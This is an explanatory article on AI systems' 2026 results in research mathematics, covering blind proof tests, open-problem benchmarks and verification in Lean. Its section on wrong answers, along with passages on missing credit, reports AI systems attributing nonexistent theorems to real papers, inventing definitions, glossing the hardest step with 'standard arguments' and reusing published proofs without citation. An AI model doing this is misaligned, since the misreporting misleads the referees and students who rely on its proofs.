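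Closeness to existing papers was a better guide. The discrete geometry problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved a 1977 conjecture that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to be twisted into a Möbius band. For the test, Schwartz replaced the paper with triangles that stretch along some edges and shrink along others, so that his published theorem no longer applied but its method still did. Three systems solved the problem by adapting Schwartz's proof. One harness followed Schwartz's paper almost line by line in places, down to the labels of the points, without citing it. The UCLA solution cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's, and a referee, evidently Schwartz, wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not."

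ChatGPT did this with Rajagopal's framework, but without the acknowledgement. This doesn't explain every result, though. On the stochastic equation, which describes a randomly shaken string with a singular push at zero, ProofCouncil found a different route from the contributors' and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated that solution essentially flawless. The contributors had needed a team in which some people knew one half of the method and others knew the other half.

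### What the wrong answers looked like

The referees judged 19 of the 39 solutions from June to be beyond repair and three more to need major work. Some of these were presented as partial solutions, but others looked complete.

On the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT derived the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the one ChatGPT quoted was essentially the problem itself. On the stochastic equation, ChatGPT used a real result that holds *almost* everywhere as though it held everywhere, at the step it had identified as the key point in its write-up. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting this error. On the von Neumann algebra problem, Momus used a made-up definition of the property it was supposed to prove.

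The referees repeatedly found that the AI systems' proofs gave meticulous detail for routine steps but justified the hardest step with a phrase like "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the claim. This is a bad place for a gap because a beginner can check the routine steps but usually not the hard one.

### October: nine out of ten

The third round tested newer models between 2 and 5 October on problems with proofs of up to twelve pages. Reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University and scored correctness from −1 to 1, with 0 for no answer, so for the first time a system could lose points by submitting nonsense. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports how many solutions scored at least 0.5, which the organisers counted as correct. The models come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

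| System | Main models | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and four others | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

The single prompt to GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for all ten problems, while ProofCouncil cost $1,888, according to First Proof (2026). In four months, OpenAI's model went from five problems right to seven, and its cost fell by more than two thirds. The two rounds aren't strictly comparable because the problems and scoring changed, but longer proofs should, if anything, have made the October round harder.

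A harness doesn't always help. MerLean uses GPT-6 Astra but got three fewer problems right than GPT-6 Astra alone. Siege, which Anthropic supplied, answered five of the ten problems and got three right. The penalty for wrong answers seems to have had some effect on Siege, but with two of its five answers wrong, it isn't yet good at judging its own proofs.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Reviewers thought it was generally weaker than the best model of December 2025. A student without access to the leading companies' systems would have been using a system nearly a year out of date.

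Citations had improved but were still poor. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions credited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for their writing. Still, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. The next round is due in the first half of January 2027.

### Questions that nobody has answered

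Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a set of questions that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to answer. Each comes with a program that checks any proposed solution, so nobody has to referee a proof. This works when the answer is an object that is hard to find but easy to check.

A Hadamard matrix is a good example. It is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Here is one with four rows:

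| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + |
| + | − | + | − |
| + | + | − | − |
| + | − | − | + |

For decades nobody could find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, which is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill a grid that size, far too many to search. Checking a finished grid only requires comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which a laptop can do almost instantly. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI, but only provisionally, in case the people turned out to have supplied the main ideas.

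Scoring these results has been difficult. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem AI solved was solved in March by GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted by two people, and that Epoch then found three other models could solve it at least some of the time. Epoch later removed the problem because it wasn't notable enough to include. In August a team made heavy use of AI to settle a famous question about M23, a group of symmetries with about ten million elements. One member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the machine reasoning, so Epoch credited the humans. In September, after several more such cases, Epoch added the label "human + AI" for problems where AI was instrumental but not autonomous.

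Epoch last enlarged the set at the end of July, to 50 problems. They range from "moderately interesting", which means at least ten years old and tried by two or more independent teams, up to "breakthrough", which means a solution would be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. They lean towards combinatorics and number theory, because problems in those fields more often require finding a concrete object. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. It also acknowledges that AI may be especially good at searching for concrete objects. A high score would therefore be quite informative for a student in number theory, but less so for a student whose thesis is one long argument about an abstract theory.

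Epoch's other set avoids that limitation by requiring proofs in Lean. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures still open in August 2026. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with 72 hours, a budget of $300 and no internet. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

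That 3% depends heavily on the budget. The same run of GPT-6 Astra disproved another conjecture, but the result didn't count because it cost $405, which was over the limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI. So a quarter of the problems, which Bloom had picked for their difficulty, were solved in about two months.

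AI systems also solve a small fraction of the problems in larger, less selective sets. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports an agent that settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each, and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's October release covered 372 of about 4,000 problems the company had tried. OpenAI counts 63% of those 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems it tried.

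### How reliable is a model on an ordinary research question?

The best single estimate, from October, is that one prompt to a leading model solves about seven in ten lemma-sized questions (those with proofs of a dozen pages or less), and an expensive harness solves about nine in ten. But this estimate rests on only ten problems. A model that could solve 40% of such problems would still get seven or more right about one time in 18, and a model that could solve 90% would get seven or fewer right about one time in 14, so any rate between 40% and 90% fits a score of seven reasonably well.

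The test is also easier than research in some ways and harder in others. First Proof's problems are cleanly stated, and somebody already knows that each has a short proof. A student's own question may be false, badly posed or far harder than it looks, so seven in ten is too high on that count. But the systems got one attempt with no conversation, while a student can try again, split the problem up or share a supervisor's hunch, as O'Donnell did with Conitzer's problem. For a question that a capable supervisor believes is within reach, these differences probably roughly cancel out. For a well-known question that specialists have tried and failed to answer, the success rate is a few in a hundred at a few hundred dollars a try, and it rises with spending.

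The results don't show that any field is safe from AI. In June the systems failed on the problems in metric geometry, tropical geometry and von Neumann algebras, but there was only one from each field, and four months later at least one system solved each problem in the new set.

June's probability problem suggests a difference in the kind of work instead. In this problem, a set of weights adds up to 1, and each weight is kept with probability p. The question is for which p the kept weights total at least p with probability at least p. The contributors proved the inequality for all very small p, mainly by noticing a link to a 1980s conjecture about sums of real numbers. None of the four systems made that link, but ProofCouncil still passed because it proved the inequality for a family of values that the contributors hadn't covered.

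## Which long-standing open problems has AI solved?

The First Proof questions each mattered to a handful of specialists. Between May and November 2026, AI systems also settled problems that whole fields had worked on for decades, and in one case for 167 years. These are the main ones:

| 2026 | Question | Answer | Who ran the model | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Can n points in the plane have far more pairs at the same distance than a grid has? | Yes | OpenAI, testing an unreleased model | Others reused the method within a week |
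| July | Can polynomial formulas that pass a certain test always be reversed? | No | Levent Alpöge, with Claude | Direct calculation |
| 1 August | Ten problems, from geometry to quantum computing | Various | OpenAI; people helped write the papers | Lean, for all ten |
| 6 October | About 4,000 problems | Results on 372 | OpenAI, mostly with one prompt each | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| 26 October | Does the logic problem 3-SAT need exponential time? | No | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Lean, then simpler proofs |
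| 20 November | Do the primes keep as close to their predicted number as Riemann thought? | Yes | Alpöge, with Claude | Lean, with several checking programs |
| 23 November | Is a matrix's permanent much harder to compute than its determinant? | Yes | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Lean, for both proofs |

### Points at the same distance

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. A finer grid with spacing 1/√65 gives more, because each point away from the edge has 16 neighbours one unit away. There are 16 because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a neighbour can be 1 step across and 8 up, for example, or 7 across and 4 down.

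The number 65 is good for this because of how its prime factors, 5 and 13, behave once you allow i, the square root of −1. Then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choose one factor from each pair and multiply them:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

These correspond to steps on the grid, 4 across and 7 up, or 8 across and 1 down, both of length √65. Each further prime that splits in this way doubles the number of steps, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32 neighbours. But the primes that split get larger, and the grid has to be large enough to contain the steps, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

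OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. The proof still chooses one factor from each pair, but it uses a different number system. With i, a prime like 5 splits into a single pair of factors. In some number systems with 2d dimensions, it splits into d pairs, so one small prime gives 2^d choices. The grid now has 2d dimensions and needs more points, roughly C^d for some constant C. If C were 1,000, each point in a grid of n = 1,000^d points would have about 2^d neighbours, which is about n^0.1. The number of points and the number of neighbours both grow exponentially in d, so the number of neighbours stays a fixed power of n.

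To place the points in the plane, the construction keeps only one pair of coordinates for each. The steps have length 1 in every pair, so they still have length 1 in the plane. As d grows, the small primes might stop splitting or the grid might become too sparse, but number theorists have known for decades how to build infinite towers of number systems that avoid both problems.

The new step was applying existing ingredients to a question about points in the plane. Most people who thought about the question probably believed Erdős was right and looked for a proof. The idea also resembles the sumset construction that ChatGPT found for Gowers the same month, which used separate small multiplications in place of one long chain.

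Other mathematicians could read the proof and use it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week people had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that followed. In one of them, Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which held that any k numbers have close to k² different sums or close to k² different products.

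### July and August

Claude Fable 5 has disproved the Jacobian conjecture. It was working on the problem on 19 July for Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that move points around, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). You can reverse this one with another polynomial formula, (x − y², y). A test using derivatives tells you whether a formula is reversible close to each point, and the conjecture was that any polynomial formula that passes the simplest form of this test has a polynomial reverse. Claude's counterexample passes the test but has no polynomial reverse. Anyone with algebra software can confirm a counterexample like this.

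More disproofs followed on social media. The Algorithmic Bridge lists those of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture on 23 July and Maxwell's 153-year-old conjecture on 30 July. Maxwell's conjecture limits the number of points where the forces from a set of electric charges can cancel out. A reader of that month's news could reasonably have concluded that AI was good at finding counterexamples and not much else.

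OpenAI's ten results of 1 August made this harder to believe. They came from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. Finding all ten solutions used about $2,000 of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) at the list price of Sol, a cheaper model, or about $200 per problem. According to OpenAI, the system generated the mathematical arguments. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model formalised each argument in Lean.

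Only some of the ten are disproofs. One determines, in every dimension, the largest possible volume of a convex shape that has its centre of mass at a grid point and no other grid point inside. In the plane the answer is 4.5, attained by the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Another answers a question Erdős asked about joining every two people in a room with a line in one of k colours, without making a triangle of a single colour. This is possible for at most 5 people with two colours and 16 with three. Erdős asked how quickly this maximum grows as colours are added, and the model proved that it grows faster than any exponential. A third result constructs a group (a system of symmetries) that finite shuffles can't imitate closely. Nobody had known whether such groups, called non-sofic, exist.

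Alpöge and Claude also found that the six-sphere has a complex structure, a result Alpöge announced on 23 August. The six-sphere is the six-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a ball, and having a complex structure means that complex numbers can serve as coordinates on it in a consistent way. Geometers had long tried and failed to determine whether it has one. Quanta Magazine quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the First Proof organisers, calling the nearly 100-page paper "so poorly written". A few days earlier, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had proved that the Euler equations for a fluid without friction can break down, and OpenAI later announced the same for the more famous Navier–Stokes equations, as Scientific American reported.

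### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. They cover 17 fields, according to 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese guide to the release. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI published them on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten.

People did much less here than in Alpöge's projects. According to Torres's (2026) digest of the news coverage, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, most results came from a single prompt. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Besides the problems that OpenAI counts as fully solved, the model settled special cases of another 27%. Ninety of the 372 problems appear on a list of the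 500 most important open problems, though AI systems drew up that list. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results, and OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts within four days.

One of the larger results concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has a solution in whole numbers (x = 3, y = 5) and others in fractions, such as x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. Other equations, such as x² + y² = 3, have no solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions stayed open because the obvious strategy was to use equations to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions and then reuse the 1970 result, and nobody could do the first step. The model's 62-page proof that there is no algorithm for fractions either does not require picking out the whole numbers.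 It depends on two other papers in the same release.

Another is the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a list of rules, each connecting two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Suppose the unknowns are hours on a five-hour clock and the rules are

x − y = 1
y − z = 1
z − x = 1

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 3, so you can satisfy any two of the rules but never all three. Subhash Khot conjectured that for long lists of rules with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to satisfy even a tiny fraction of the rules when you know that some choice satisfies almost all of them. If he is right, the approximate methods we already have for many practical optimisation problems are the best that any efficient algorithm can achieve, unless P = NP.

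The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as Aaronson, now her husband, has known her. On the night of the release she texted him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a very long way of writing out a solution, so that a spot check of a few symbols exposes a wrong one. The new code is different from the variants used in human attempts, which specialists call the long code and the short code.

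Roman Sauer, by contrast, recognized his own method. His favourite trick replaces a geometric space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later extended in another paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Sauer describes being stunned to find the trick and both papers in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The same release therefore contains a construction that one expert found alien and another expert's own method, applied to problems where he had not thought of trying it.

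Some results are theoretically important but have no practical use. The release includes a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Aaronson gives the new count as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, though the number of nines is approximate. Even for numbers with 10^100 digits, this would save less than a trillionth of the work.

### Two results about hard computation

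In the logic problem 3-SAT, you get a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each involving up to three yes-or-no variables, and have to decide whether some choice of values satisfies them all. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 choices. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but before October every known method still took time of the form c^n for n variables, with c above 1.3. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the best possible c is greater than 1. Hundreds of papers assumed it to prove that other problems are hard.

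On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis by its AI, with a proof in Lean. For any c above 1, the new algorithm is faster than c^n once n is large enough. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

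A stronger version of the hypothesis, known as SETH, was also disproved, only a few months after one of the five papers that built on the unit-distance disproof had relied on it. In that paper, Saha, Xu and Ye used the new geometry to show that finding the two points furthest apart in a set takes quadratic time if SETH is true. The problem may still take quadratic time, but their result is no longer a reason to believe so.

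The other result compares two quantities that you can compute from a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows a, b and c, d, they are

determinant = ad − bc
permanent = ad + bc

For larger grids, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of products with one number from each row and column. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign and the permanent gives none. With 20 rows there are about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The determinant is still easy to compute, because you can subtract one row from another without changing it, and after a few rounds most of the numbers are zero. Subtracting rows changes the permanent, so this shortcut fails.

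In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no shortcut for computing the permanent of a grid of numbers, a claim written VP ≠ VNP. Progress was so slow that one of OpenAI's August results counted as an advance for showing that any formula for the permanent of a grid with n rows must have a length of at least about n⁴/log n. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that no fixed power of n is enough, both with versions in Lean. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes the releases. A thesis that improved n⁴ to n⁵ would have been respectable in September, but the November proofs would have superseded it.

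### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion. The logarithmic integral, a formula from the nineteenth century, overestimates this count by 1,701. The Riemann hypothesis implies that, however far you count, the formula's error stays close to the square root of the number you count up to, or smaller. For a billion, the square root is about 31,600. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros control the error. All the zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the hypothesis is that they lie exactly on its centre line.

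AI systems approached the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In early August, Claude raised the share of zeros that provably lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. It found this result while attempting a proof of the whole hypothesis, which a member of staff had asked for. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) follows one stage of that work through the transcript of a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts and instructs). In a run of three hours and 34 minutes, the sub-agent found that the approach in its instructions didn't work, then reused the same mathematical object in a way the instructions hadn't suggested. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

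In a proof released in October, OpenAI's model showed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in the outer eighth of the critical strip on either side. Earlier proofs had excluded zeros only from a region at each edge that narrows with height. The new result also improves estimates of how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 4 × 10^97 primes below 10^100. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the October result limits the error in the predicted count to around 10^88, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to around 10^50. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who had never imagined that anyone would prove this much without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

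Six weeks later Alpöge and Claude did prove it, along with a generalisation to the functions that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. They drew on a method that Sergei Stepanov developed around 1969 for a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. For example, y² = x³ + x + 1 has eight solutions on a five-hour clock, where 5 is the same as 0. For an equation like this on a clock with q hours, where q is prime, you expect about q solutions, and the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis limits the deviation to 2√q. Here the deviation is 3 and the limit is about 4.5.

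Stepanov's idea was to build a polynomial that vanishes at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so there are at most D solutions. This bound is too crude, but if the polynomial vanishes m times at each solution, as (x − 2)³ does three times at x = 2, there are at most D/m solutions. A bound as sharp as the one the Riemann hypothesis gives requires m to be about √q.

You can find how many times a polynomial vanishes at a point by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no derivatives, and this had been the obstacle to carrying the argument over to ordinary primes. In the announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge compares what was missing to "differentiating whole numbers". Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar situation involving theta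 lifts, which are standard operations in number theory that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry.

Claude then proposed chaining theta lifts, with each doing the job of one extra order of vanishing. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have length √X, so primes up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and added, "what else could it be?", probably because √X matches the √q in Stepanov's argument. The proposal is still strange, because a theta lift is already a complicated operation and a chain that grows with the problem would look hopeless to most people.

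Alpöge says that a person found the simplified setting and the direction for the proof, and that near the end "Claude far outpaced me". The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) couldn't tell how much of Alpöge's string of results comes from skill with AI and how much from access to better models and more computing, but guessed "surely some of both". In Alpöge's timeline, 41 days passed between OpenAI's announcement on 6 October and the generalised result on 16 November. The idea for the simplified setting may be older, since Torres's summary of Quanta's account describes months of repeated work with Claude.

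Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected it around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Terence Tao had guessed around 2050 a month earlier, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many would take almost 14 years at 50 pages a day. People could therefore judge the proof only by the checks that Lean users could run.

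The verification took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that Mathlib, the shared library of formalised mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. It also certifies that dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, that two separate tools confirmed the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and that several checking programs, some independent of Lean's developers, accepted the proof.

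The last step matters because of the kind of bug that Trail of Bits exposed in September. Joachim Breitner wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, that summer, after AI models had become good at finding bugs in the older checkers. Breitner's remedy, described in *Riemann con leche* (2026), is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, ran a separate check on the university's computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and an independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems depend. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. This proof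 passed six checkers the following day.

People can't yet follow the proof, though. Rubinstein is writing a guide with help from AI systems made by three companies, and the draft of 22 November was 265 pages long. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements and explains how they fit together, but relies on the Lean code to prove them. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still lists the problem as active. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

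On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, and rushed to release it before it was finished. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

### Thirty-two of the top hundred

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2 December 2026), a blog post, tries to measure how unusual this year was. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and records when each was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. No earlier year had more than four. Since at most 31 were resolved in those 34 years, the recent rate is at least 70 times the old one.

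Because the list is based on counting mentions, nobody chose the problems to make AI look good. But counting favours conjectures that other papers assume, such as the Riemann hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, over equally hard questions that nothing else depends on. The ranking therefore measures a problem's importance to other mathematicians better than its difficulty. AI probably did not solve all 32 alone, since djbinder describes the recent solutions as coming from AI or from people with heavy AI assistance. Even so, a factor of 70 would still be large if many entries on the list were disputed.

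In the same analysis, counterexamples are a minority of AI results, despite the impression that July gave. Among the top 300 problems, they make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The share is nearly the same in the October release, at 78 of 372 results, or 21%. AI systems may still be better at finding counterexamples than at proving things, but any such advantage is too small to show up in these totals.

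Most of the hundred are presumably still open. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which carries the same prize as the Riemann hypothesis, predicts how many solutions in fractions certain cubic equations have. The October manuscripts prove the full conjecture for almost all members of certain infinite families of these equations.

P versus NP is the most famous problem still open. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*, in Quanta Magazine, described it as open on 3 December. The two autumn results on computation don't settle it. A 3-SAT algorithm that runs faster than exponential time can still take far longer than polynomial time, as one needing 2^√n steps would. VP ≠ VNP concerns only calculations that add and multiply.

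Experts disagree about how long P versus NP will stay open. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026) explains that he sees no good approach and expects never to see a proof. In the week after the Riemann announcement, prediction markets raised the chance of an answer before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks that was an overreaction, but that 5% had been too low.

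## What does the evidence leave out?

The famous results of 2026 are all successes, and in most cases a company decided which ones to announce. They leave out a lot, including the problems that the same systems tried and couldn't solve.

### Ten out of how many?

OpenAI called its ten August results "a selection" and gave no count of the problems its model had tried. If it tried 12, it solved about five in six, and a mathematician with five similar questions could expect answers to about four. At $300 an attempt, each solution would cost $360 on average. If it tried 1,000, the ten proofs would be just as correct, but the model would have solved only one problem in a hundred. The mathematician would then have about a 5% chance of getting even one answer, and each solution would cost $30,000 on average, almost all of it spent on failed attempts.

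The real figure is probably nearer the second case. Frank Calegari, who writes the blog Persiflage, passed on a rumour in August that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate about 2%. In *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), he concedes that the source may not be much of an insider and that confirmation bias may be at work, but finds the number about what one would expect. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* also reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI said on the record that the model had failed on other major problems.

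OpenAI did give a total in October, reporting 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Leech and colleagues compare this with the 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Different lists of problems could easily produce a gap that large, so a success rate means little unless readers know which problems were on the list.

A success rate means more when the list of problems is public and stays the same. In May, the Google DeepMind agent settled 9% of the 492 conjectures about number sequences that it tried. Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, then turned the same 492 into a test for any general-purpose language model, accepting only a Lean proof of a conjecture or its negation. By late August, the best model had settled 147, or 30%. The two efforts used different systems and perhaps different budgets, so not all of the rise is progress, but a rate that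 triples in three months is a poor basis for planning several years ahead.

Reports of failure go out of date just as fast. On 6 October OpenAI had only a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and six weeks later Alpöge and Claude had proved it. Successes may also be undercounted. One of Calegari's readers had heard that OpenAI was holding back plenty of results. Calegari didn't know whether this was true, but he thought it was clear that one can now generate a huge number of results that a reasonable journal, if not a great one, would publish.

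None of this makes the published proofs less valid. But it matters to anyone predicting how a model will do on a particular problem, because that prediction depends almost entirely on the success rate.

### Proofs that already existed

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. In fact the model had found existing papers. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Thomas Bloom explained that when his website lists a problem as open, it means he doesn't know of a solution, and somebody may have published one decades ago. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

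Finding those papers was useful, as Terence Tao and others noted at the time. A language model can match a question to a paper that answers it in different words, which an ordinary keyword search will miss. But a proof the model has looked up reads much like one it has worked out.

People have been more careful since then, though the counting is still messy. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* reports that, as of January 2026, 15 Erdős problems had moved from open to solved since Christmas, and AI was credited in 11 of the solutions. Tao counted eight problems on which AI had made progress.

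The blind tests rule out already published answers, and in October the best system still solved nine of ten problems. Earlier publication is hardly a concern for the most famous problems, because people would have noticed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The risk is greatest for small questions that few people follow. Of OpenAI's 372 October problems, 90 are on the AI-made list of the 500 most important. It would be surprising if none of the other 282 had already been answered.

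All of this screening still leaves the problem of missing credit, which Schwartz encountered in the June test. One critic told Scientific American, "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism." The complaint is fair, but a theorem can be new even if its proof uses an old method, and many PhD theses consist of such theorems.

### Three manuscripts withdrawn in a day

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October and had withdrawn three of them by the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the cause was a single sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three, about Weil classes, would have proved a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

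The 2.4% figure (17 of 722 manuscripts) includes only mistakes found in the first few days. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for frontier mathematics, and papers written by humans do contain many errors. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups this autumn.

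Some of the October manuscripts depend more heavily on one another than others do, and nobody had time to test one before the next built on it. The proof that no algorithm can determine whether an equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other papers from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 5% chance of containing a fatal mistake, the proof would have about a 14% chance of failing.

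A complete Lean proof would have caught the sign error. Four days after the release, 58% of the results, or about 216 problems, still had no such proof. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." A student who wants to use one of these results in a thesis would have to check it first, which could take longer than the project itself.

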